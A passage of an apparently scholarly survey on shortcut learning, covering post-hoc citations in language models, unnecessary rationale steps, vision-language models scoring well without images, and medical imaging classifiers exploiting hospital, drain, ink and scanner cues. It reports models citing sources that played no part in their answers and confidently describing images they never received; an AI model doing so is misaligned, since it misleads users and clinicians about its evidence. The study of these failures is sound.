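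One remedy makes the model judge whether its context is sufficient to answer the question. Each question comes in three versions, two that each lack one supporting paragraph and one that lacks only an irrelevant paragraph. The model gets credit for its answer only if it judges all three correctly. This lowered the answer score a model could get through disconnected reasoning, which doesn't combine information across the supporting paragraphs, from 59.8 to 40.7, so some shortcuts remained. *MuSiQue* (2021) instead builds questions from linked single-step questions, choosing combinations in which one answer is needed to find the next.

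Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts. If such a model has learned that the reserve protects bonobos and connects this correctly to the other paragraph, the test would still count its answer as disconnected.

### Citations added after the answer

Memory matters more for current language models, which have already learned much of what is in the documents they cite. Wallat and colleagues distinguish three ways of producing cited answers. Some systems write the answer first and then search for a source. Others read retrieved documents, write an answer without citations, and then find sources for it in a second search. In both cases, the citation is chosen after the answer is written, so it can't show how the answer was produced, even if the source supports it. In the third design, the model writes the citations along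 with the answer, so they may be faithful to how it produced the answer, but this isn't guaranteed.

Wallat and colleagues tested the third design with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give cited answers. They added phrases from its answers to other documents, as in the Heath Ledger example. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

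The 55% is hard to interpret without a control. In their replication, Khan and Bhuyan found that a smaller model cited such documents somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90% of cases after the phrase was added. Without the phrase, the figure was 100%, because they had selected documents that the model already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the right claim, adding the phrase did change the rate, by 11 to 20 percentage points.

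Testing whether the answer itself depends on a document requires changing the relevant information in that document. Wallat and colleagues list this dependence as a separate condition for a faithful citation. After such a change, the model should give a different answer or rely on something else.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones and adjusted the questions to match. All nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 percentage points, and the largest drop, for a small OLMo 3 model on one type of question, was 15.7 points. Familiar content therefore helps models reason. But when they got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so few of their errors came from reciting a remembered answer that contradicted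 the text.

This is good evidence that models can work from a document when memory doesn't help. It doesn't show whether they rely on the document or on memory when the two agree, as they do for most true answers with correct citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot answer this question. It uses activation patching, which replaces parts of a model's internal activity, to find the components that influence its citations.

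### Reasons behind a correct verdict

Models can also justify an answer with a written rationale instead of a source. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, had large language models judge whether social media claims were real or fake and explain each verdict step by step. The explanations typically had more than ten steps. A common way to select good explanations for training is to keep those with a correct verdict.

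To check this method, Wang and colleagues measured how much each step contributes. If x is the claim, E the full rationale and ŷ the verdict, the contribution of step l is

Δ_l = log P(ŷ | x, E) − log P(ŷ | x, E without step l).

Of the steps behind correct verdicts, 42.85% had a negative Δ, meaning the verdict became more probable without the step. Most of the other steps had a Δ close to zero. The share of negative steps was almost the same behind incorrect verdicts, at 41.55%.

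Wang and colleagues also counted how many of each rationale's best steps were needed to support the verdict about as strongly as the whole rationale. Two steps were enough for about 2.8% of the correct rationales, and four or fewer for about 12.9%. They conclude that many correct verdicts come with rationales that are unnecessary, insufficient or both.

Removing one step at a time underestimates the importance of steps that support the same conclusion, so a small Δ is weaker evidence that a step is unnecessary than it seems. Suppose two steps each refute a claim, and the probability of "fake" is 0.98 with both, 0.97 with either one and 0.60 with neither. Removing one step gives a Δ of only ln(0.98/0.97) ≈ 0.01, while removing both gives ln(0.98/0.60) ≈ 0.49.

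The threshold for sufficiency may also be too strict. As printed, it requires the log-probability from the selected steps to be at least 0.99 times the log-probability from the full rationale. Log-probabilities are negative, so the selected steps must give the verdict a slightly higher probability than the full rationale does, about 0.901 if the full rationale gives 0.900. The results still show that a correct verdict is little evidence about the individual steps offered for it, much as many FEVER verdicts can be predicted from the claim alone.

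### Picture questions without the picture

Removing the picture from a question is a simple way to test whether the question needs it. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gave language models only the text of questions from six picture benchmarks. Some questions contained their own answer, such as one about the shape of a "round dirt circle", and others needed only general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, a set about scientific diagrams, at least six of eight language models answered correctly.

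The same work proposes two measures. *Multi-modal gain* is a model's score with pictures minus its score without them. *Multi-modal leakage* is its score without pictures minus the score of the language model it was built from, or zero if that is negative. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with pictures and 43.6% without, and its underlying language model scored 25.7%. The gain is 1.2 points and the leakage 17.9, which suggests that training on pictures had also exposed the model to benchmark questions. Part of the leakage arises because the language model refused to answer some questions. With two sample questions in the prompt, which reduces refusals, it scored 35.1%, and the leakage falls to 8.5 points.

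Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to filter out questions that did not need a picture. MMStar kept 1,500 questions after discarding those that more than two of eight language models could answer and reviewing the rest by hand. Language models did about as well as guessing, or worse, on the remaining questions. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave four language models ten attempts at each MMMU question and removed a question if at least three of the models usually got it right. It also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.7% to 54.0%.

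One example question asked for the labels of the stages of a viral infection shown in a figure. A language model replied that it saw no image but still chose the right option, because only one option listed the stages in their usual order.

Such a filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering could answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MMMU-Pro and two biomedical benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, leaving out the pictures without telling the models. The table gives accuracy without and with pictures.

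| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% / 76.0% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 43.8% / 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% / 68.0% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 44.9% / 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% / 81.0% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 32.1% / 68.8% |

Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks without the images. Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so guessing gives 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% there with images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its raw accuracy but only about 53% of its accuracy above chance, (43.9 − 20)/(65.5 − 20).

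Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without pictures was always higher than the accuracy that pictures added. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on both biomedical benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, for example, pictures added 39.9 points to an accuracy of 37.9%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models with pictures and the least accurate without them.

428 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions and 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions remained after removing every question that at least one of the three models answered correctly without the picture. GPT-5.1 then scored 67.1% on MMMU-Pro but only 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. This filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. A model that ignored the pictures and always repeated its earlier answers would score 0% on the remaining questions, so the new scores understate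 how well the models use the pictures.

Other work confirms that the problem is common but not universal. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy on AI2D from the text alone. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58% to 64% on three video benchmarks without the video. But *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark with no sizable set of questions answerable from the text. Without the image, six open models lost 34 to 61 points on its basic questions.

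How much the picture helps also varies with the models and the test procedure. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured a gain of 77.3 points from the picture on document questions in DocVQA, but only 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, where Asadi and colleagues' figures imply gains of 17 to 40 points. The 1.2-point result is weak evidence that the medical pictures are useless, because it comes from an exploratory test that used different models and cut off long answers.

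### Medical questions

Medical questions often include a written case history, which can point to the diagnosis without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. The results for three of their six models, with and without images, were as follows.

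| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM, image necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% / 82.9% | 80.9% / 67.6% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% / 74.9% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% / 68.9% | 66.9% / 37.3% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions. GPT-4o scored lower because it often declined to answer without the image. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than chance, even though the question text was often little more than a request for the diagnosis.

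Some of the clues were in the answer options. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, it fell to 20.0%, exactly chance. The same replacement raised its accuracy with images to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. The original wrong options must therefore have helped the model find the right one without images, perhaps because it remembered the combination of options.

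Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on ReXVQA, a large set of questions and answers about chest X-rays. On the held-out test set, it outperformed every vision-language model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations comparable to the reference ones. As with any partial-input baseline, this result shows a weakness in the dataset but not how the other models reached their answers. Unlike the model, the radiologists had no chance to learn patterns in the dataset from more than half a million training questions.

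Models also describe images they were never given, so a correct answer can come with a detailed account of evidence that doesn't exist. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about missing images, and the models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. For missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro's invented findings were biased towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

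GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and told it to guess than when the image was removed without any notice. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as though it had an image, but they did not establish this. *Mirage Probes* (2026) finds signs of two different processes in open models. In one, the model behaves as though it had an image, and in the other, it answers from patterns in the text.

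### When prior knowledge is legitimate

One reply to all these results is that answering from prior knowledge is not a fault. Doctors can reasonably suspect pneumonia from a cough and a fever, and the clinicians who worked with Gu and colleagues rated the JAMA questions as mostly solvable from the text. GPT-5's score of 82.9% without images is therefore not a sign of cheating on such questions. Users who only want correct answers have no reason to care whether the model used the cited evidence.

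Prior knowledge is a problem when someone uses the score to claim that the model can use the evidence, such as by interpreting X-rays, or when the system cites a source that played no part in its answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. Readers might still welcome a document that confirms the answer, but the system should present it as confirmation rather than as the source of the answer.

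Conclusions based on prior knowledge should also change when the evidence contradicts them strongly enough. Suppose the case history makes diagnosis A nine times as likely as B, and the X-ray shows a finding that is 20 times as likely under B as under A. The odds of A to B are then 9 to 20, so the probability of A falls from 90% to about 31%. Someone who combines both sources switches to B, while someone who ignores the image stays with A. When the image agrees with the history, both give the same answer, so they would get the same score on a benchmark made up of such cases.

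Gu and colleagues tried to make the image informative in 40 NEJM questions by replacing it with one that fitted a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it often missed the answer that the new image supported. They concede that some new images may have been harder to interpret, which would also lower accuracy.

If the image is missing, a system can still give a useful answer from the case history, provided it discloses that it had no image. When the question cannot be settled without the image, the system should ask for it. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 image-dependent questions, the lowest in the comparison, mostly because it refused to answer without the image, which was the right response.

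## Medical imaging

Models can answer many medical benchmark questions without the image because the text reveals the answer. A classifier that receives only a scan cannot do this, but the scan contains a lot of information about the patient's treatment, the hospital and the equipment. Any of this can predict the label without being a sign of the disease, and premise 3 then fails as it does with water in pictures of boats.

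Medical datasets are especially prone to letting systems pass verification with uninformative evidence. Images of a given disease are scarce, so researchers pool images from hospitals that differ in their patients and scanners. Hospitals take many images after treatment has begun, with tubes and drains in place. Clinicians draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and radiology technicians put metal letters in the picture to mark left and right. The labels often come from software that searches radiologists' written reports, so they also depend on what each hospital's radiologists tend to write.

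### Pneumonia and the hospital's identity

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images. Zech and colleagues write that this difference is likely because most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and because the software that labelled them counted a report as positive if it mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

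They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With such different disease rates, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does well:

- Of the 15,868 images with pneumonia, 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, a share of 0.915.
- Of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, 27,881 came from Mount Sinai, a share of 0.201.
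- The rule ranks a pair correctly if the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. If both are from the same hospital, it is right half the time. This gives an AUC of 0.915 × 0.799 + ½ × (0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799) ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule and 0.931 for the network on their test images. But the network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, which anyone could have discovered by scoring each hospital separately. At a third site, in Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815.

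Another network, trained to identify the source of an image, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal letters were a strong but unnecessary cue. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the letters would not have solved the problem.

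Even when all the data come from one hospital, a network may be able to predict disease partly from where a scan was taken. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

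To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the rate at each hospital varied between datasets. The second column below is calculated from these rates in the same way as the 0.86 above.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC on new images from both | Network's AUC in Indiana |
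|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on new images from the same two hospitals. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the datasets were built to differ only in how the disease was distributed. The apparent decline in Indiana is less certain, because the data from there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the five results overlap.

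### COVID-19 with the lungs blacked out

Early in the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their negative images from another. Any visible feature found in only one collection then predicts the label with a precision of 1. Morgana cannot expose such a cue, because no negative image contains the features found only in the positive collection. Comparing environments, as invariant rationalization does, also fails if each collection is treated as an environment, because each contains only one label.

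*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from publications and websites, and negative ones from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. The network did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from the same region, also did poorly on the other dataset. The same gap appeared with simpler models and when Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

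Heatmaps often highlighted the letters that mark left and right. To test whether these letters affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a probability of 1% into 99.99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The swap is a convincing invariance test, although the published figures come from a single pair of images.

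In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020), Maguolo and Nanni used a partial-input baseline. They shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels, covered the centre with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, and trained a network to identify which collection the image came from. Although the square hid most of the lungs, the network could tell any two of four collections apart with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.999.

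Maguolo and Nanni then trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest and tested them on negative images from a collection left out of training. The AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the collections, and to about 0.4 for a third, which contained children's X-rays. The result for the third was probably worse than chance because the children's X-rays resembled none of the negative images from training. One of the early systems they review used the same collection for its healthy patients and had a reported accuracy of 98%. It may have achieved much of that accuracy by distinguishing children from adults.

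DeGrave and colleagues' swapped letters show that their own network used a shortcut, whereas the black squares show only that the datasets allow one. Better data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect one type of cue. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

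### Chest drains in collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain, then labelled the drains in the test set.

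Of the pneumothorax images, 80% showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and the published overall AUC was 0.87. These three figures probably did not all use the same comparison images, because the overall AUC would then be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91. The network's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for images with drains and 60% for those without.

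The network therefore did worst on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Patients with a drain are already receiving treatment. The overall score doesn't show this weakness because treated cases are four times as common as untreated ones.

A later analysis, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), linked the same cue, chest drains, to unequal performance for men and women. Drains were not equally common in men and women, and pneumothorax detection differed significantly between them. Once the data were balanced for drains, the difference was no longer significant. An auditor who compared only the sexes would have found the performance gap but not the shortcut that caused it.

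### Ink, scale bars and missing moles

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how such ink affects a melanoma classifier trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 skin lesions without ink and again with ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

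| Pictures | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same each time, so the ink is the obvious explanation for the 41 extra false alarms. Ink was probably more common around melanomas in the training pictures, but the study didn't check this. The AUC fell only slightly because the ink raised the scores of both melanomas and harmless moles, so their order stayed mostly the same. Cropped pictures also gave better results than uncropped pictures without ink, so the surrounding skin may have contained other misleading cues. In a later test by Winkler, Sies and Fink, some scale bars superimposed on the pictures had a stronger effect. With four of them, the share of harmless moles that the classifier correctly cleared fell to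 between 0% and 43.9%.

Adding a cue shows how it affects a classifier. Removing the lesion shows how well other cues predict the diagnosis. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used two collections of skin pictures, with 872 and 2,594 images, and removed the medically useful content in three stages:

1. They blacked out the lesion but left its outline.
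2. They covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the outline.
3. They enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a picture of 299 × 299, to hide the lesion's size as well.

The researchers trained and tested a new network at each stage. Performance fell, but even at the third stage the AUC was above 0.67, the score of 157 dermatologists on a benchmark of complete images. When every pixel was black, the AUC was 0.50. The effect persisted when the networks trained on one collection and were tested on the other, so the two collections may share some cues.

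The dermatologists judged a different set of 100 pictures and had no chance to learn the dataset's patterns, which makes the comparison with them less striking. The third stage also hid less than intended. A lesion too large for the standard rectangle got a larger one, so the rectangle's size could still reveal an unusually big lesion, and its position showed where the lesion was. Part of the information may therefore have come from the mask itself, as with the one-pixel code in digit images.

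In the same work, networks given only maps of the patterns that dermatologists look for were worse at predicting the labels than networks given only the skin around the lesion.

### Knees that predict beer drinking

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, labels chosen because the images should not reveal them. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

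The networks probably predicted beer drinking from other variables, such as the clinic and its X-ray equipment. If people in one region drink more beer and their clinic uses a distinctive machine, a network can predict beer drinking by recognizing the machine. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove such cues had little success because the networks learned others instead.

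Some of the signal may have come from the knee itself. Men and women differ in their bones and in how much alcohol they drink on average, so a network could infer something about drinking from a patient's sex. Even then, the prediction would not show how beer affects knees. Researchers would probably have accepted the same AUC of 0.73 as a discovery if the label had been medically plausible, such as future joint pain.

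### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Medical systems often present a heatmap as evidence for a diagnosis. Researchers commonly check the heatmap by measuring its overlap with a radiologist's outline of the disease. In a simple version, the heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the outline.

Heatmaps do considerably worse than people on this check. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) evaluated seven heatmap methods on ten conditions. Grad-CAM, a common method, fell furthest short of human performance on small findings and those with complex shapes. Its heatmaps were more accurate when the classifier was more confident.

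Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, repeated the comparison with two classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point for each finding were inside it 88.8% of the time. The convolutional network's hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts in the NIH images but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in images from Vietnam. An enlarged heart covers a large area in a predictable place, so a hit there is weaker evidence that the map found the disease.

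A low hit rate may mean that the heatmap misrepresents what the classifier used, rather than that the classifier relied on the wrong evidence. The following example shows that a high hit rate does not prove the classifier relied on the right evidence.

### A heatmap on the right organ

Suppose hospital A has a sharp scanner and hospital B has a blurry one. Each contributes 100 chest X-rays. Ninety of A's patients have pneumonia, compared with ten of B's. A classifier measures the amount of fine texture in each of an image's four regions, averages the four values, and answers "pneumonia" if the average is above 1.5. For simplicity, all images from the same scanner have the same four values.

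| | Right lung | Left lung | Heart | Border | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | pneumonia |
| Hospital B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | no pneumonia |

The classifier detects only whether the scanner is sharp, yet it is right about 180 of the 200 patients, an accuracy of 90%. The four values also serve as its heatmap, and for every "pneumonia" answer 90% of the heatmap lies on the lungs, because sharpness shows in fine detail and the lungs contain more of it than the border of the picture. If the radiologist has outlined an infection in the right lung, the heatmap's highest point is a hit.

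The ten healthy patients at hospital A get the same heatmap as the 90 with pneumonia. Within each hospital, the system's AUC is 0.5. Sharpening an image from hospital B would change the system's prediction to "pneumonia" without any change in the patient.

The sharpness and contrast differences in COVIDx are signals of this kind. Most of the regions that Zech and colleagues examined in the NIH images also revealed which hospital the images came from.

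Drains cause a related problem because they lie in the chest, often right next to the trapped air. Zech and colleagues' heatmaps divided a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covered 32 × 32 pixels. At that resolution, the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung can fall in the same cell. The heatmap would then match the radiologist's outline whichever of the two the network had used.

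Heatmaps are better at revealing a separate object in a place where no disease could be. They highlighted the violet ink around moles and the letters on COVID-19 X-rays. Even then, someone has to recognise the object as irrelevant and test its effect, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the letters. For the knee X-rays, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the predictions about refried beans came with spurious heatmaps. A highlighted part of the knee may look like a finding, although no one knows how a dislike of beans would appear on an X-ray.

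### Do plausible heatmaps accompany correct answers?

A doctor who sees a heatmap next to a diagnosis may hope to notice when the classifier has gone wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per classifier. A radiologist's outline is not available for a new patient, so they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest:

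enrichment = share of the heatmap inside the chest region / share of the image that this region covers.

An even heatmap has an enrichment of 1. In the two-scanner example, the lungs fill half of the image, so their enrichment would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers reported were false alarms, so a warning would have been valuable. The table shows how well two signals separated correct reports from false alarms for the convolutional network. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and its threshold for reporting a finding.

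| Site | Heatmap enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was useful only in Hanoi, and even there confidence was more useful. Chapagai and colleagues then combined the two in an error detector, which they calibrated on NIH patients. Their data were compatible with an improvement of at most about 0.011. In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector for the convolutional network worse. Heatmaps concentrated on the chest had been slightly more likely to accompany errors at the NIH, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct answers, so the detector's correction was in the wrong direction.

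Enrichment is a crude measure, since a heatmap can lie entirely on the chest and still miss the disease. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a doctor could learn more from the same heatmap. But it is strong evidence against using a heatmap's general plausibility as an automatic warning, because two other heatmap methods performed similarly and the heatmaps did depend on what the networks had learned.

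For some networks, there is also a mathematical reason to expect little from the heatmap. Many convolutional networks calculate features f_k at each of N positions in the image, average each feature over the positions and add the averages with weights w_k. The class activation map, on which Grad-CAM builds, applies the same weights at each position p:

M(p) = Σ_k w_k f_k(p)

score = (1/N) Σ_p M(p) + constant

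The score is the map's average plus a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map is not independent evidence for the decision, because it is the score broken down by position. The map is faithful in this narrow sense, but it may still highlight a scanner's texture.

DeGrave and colleagues view explanation methods more favourably than Chapagai and colleagues do, and consider them a prerequisite for clinical use. The two positions are compatible if the methods serve different purposes. DeGrave and colleagues examined a network before deployment, found a suspicious pattern and tested it by editing images. Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a heatmap can identify an error in an individual patient's result, where nobody edits the image to test the explanation.

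### External tests and current models

The classic cases date from 2018 to 2020 and concern older networks. Testing at other hospitals became the standard remedy, but the results can be hard to interpret. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network had an average AUC of 0.857 at the NIH and 0.824 at Stanford for the same eight findings, a fairly small drop. But it detected 42.4% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at the NIH and only 0.8% at Stanford. The network still ranked these patients fairly well, but nearly all of them scored below the threshold set on NIH data. The average AUC for ten findings rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while the NIH labels came from reports. A change in AUC between hospitals can therefore reflect the labels as well as the classifier.

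External tests also miss shortcuts that hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is related to COVID-19 at both sites, a network can rely on it and still do well on the external test. They estimate that only a minority of their network's performance came from real signs of the disease, since half of that performance disappeared at the new hospital and some of the rest may have come from shared cues.

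The problem persists in newer models. Developers now often adapt one large pretrained model to many tasks, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to all of them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that general and medical models that process both images and text can fail on particular findings while their average accuracy looks acceptable. Some ChestX-ray14 labels are unreliable, and some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment, so the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

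*RoentMod* describes a tool that edits X-rays by adding signs of one disease to an image with no findings. The researchers then check how a model's predictions for other diseases change. In existing models, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. The models may be relying on the fact that certain diseases usually occur together. The increase could also be partly justified, since different lung diseases can look alike. The editing tool may also change more than intended.

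Finding the affected patients is harder when no record describes the cause. Auditors usually compare groups by age, sex or scanner type, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses unrecorded differences in the image signal. Searching for clusters of errors in a network's internal features can help. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for pneumothorax, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster but only 17% in a high-error one. However, the method may miss subtler image differences if the network has learned to ignore them in its internal features, even though they still lead to more errors.

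### When a shortcut is useful information

Some of these cues carry real medical information. A drain shows that a doctor has diagnosed something, and a portable scan suggests that the patient is too ill to move. Unlike a hospital's metal letters, these cues are linked to illness almost everywhere, so calling the links spurious may seem arbitrary. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers often use the word without applying the statistical test of whether a link is causal, and that their reasons for objecting to such links vary considerably.

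Whether the drain is useful depends on the question. Suppose a hospital wants to count last year's pneumothorax patients from its archive, and 80 out of 100 have a drain. A program that only detects drains would find those 80, which could be a good start. In the emergency department, the same program would find none of 100 new pneumothorax patients, because nobody has treated them yet. After treatment, doctors want to know whether the air has gone, but every patient they are checking has a drain, so the program can't distinguish those who still have air from those who don't.

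In both clinical situations, either all the patients have a drain or none do, so the drain carries 0 bits of information about the answer. It is informative only in a dataset that mixes treated and untreated patients. Testing at another hospital would not reveal this problem if that hospital's archive has the same mixture. Zech and colleagues similarly warn that a model that relies on common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use.

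The case for using the ward is stronger, because the doctor knows where the patient is before making the diagnosis, and the pneumonia rate differs between departments. However, a doctor who already takes the ward into account may count it twice. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia were about 1.43 times as high on the wards as in the emergency department. If the doctor starts from the ward's rate of 41.1%, and the classifier raises the odds by the same factor because it detects the ward's scanner, the estimate rises to about 50% with no new information about the lungs. A heatmap on the lungs would conceal this double counting, but a system that receives the ward as a separate input and lists it as a reason would let the doctor avoid it.

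## Tests for uninformative evidence and what each one misses

Every test for uninformative evidence depends on the assumption that such evidence would produce a bad result. A good result is reassuring only as far as this assumption is true, and for every common test, some datasets have a property that makes it false.

### The dispute over partial-input baselines

A classifier that receives only the hypothesis gets about 70% of SNLI's labels right. Researchers disagree about what such a high score implies and what a low score would imply.

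Feng and colleagues show that a low score can hide a trivial pattern. They add one code word to the premise of each SNLI pair and another to the hypothesis, and the two words together determine the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
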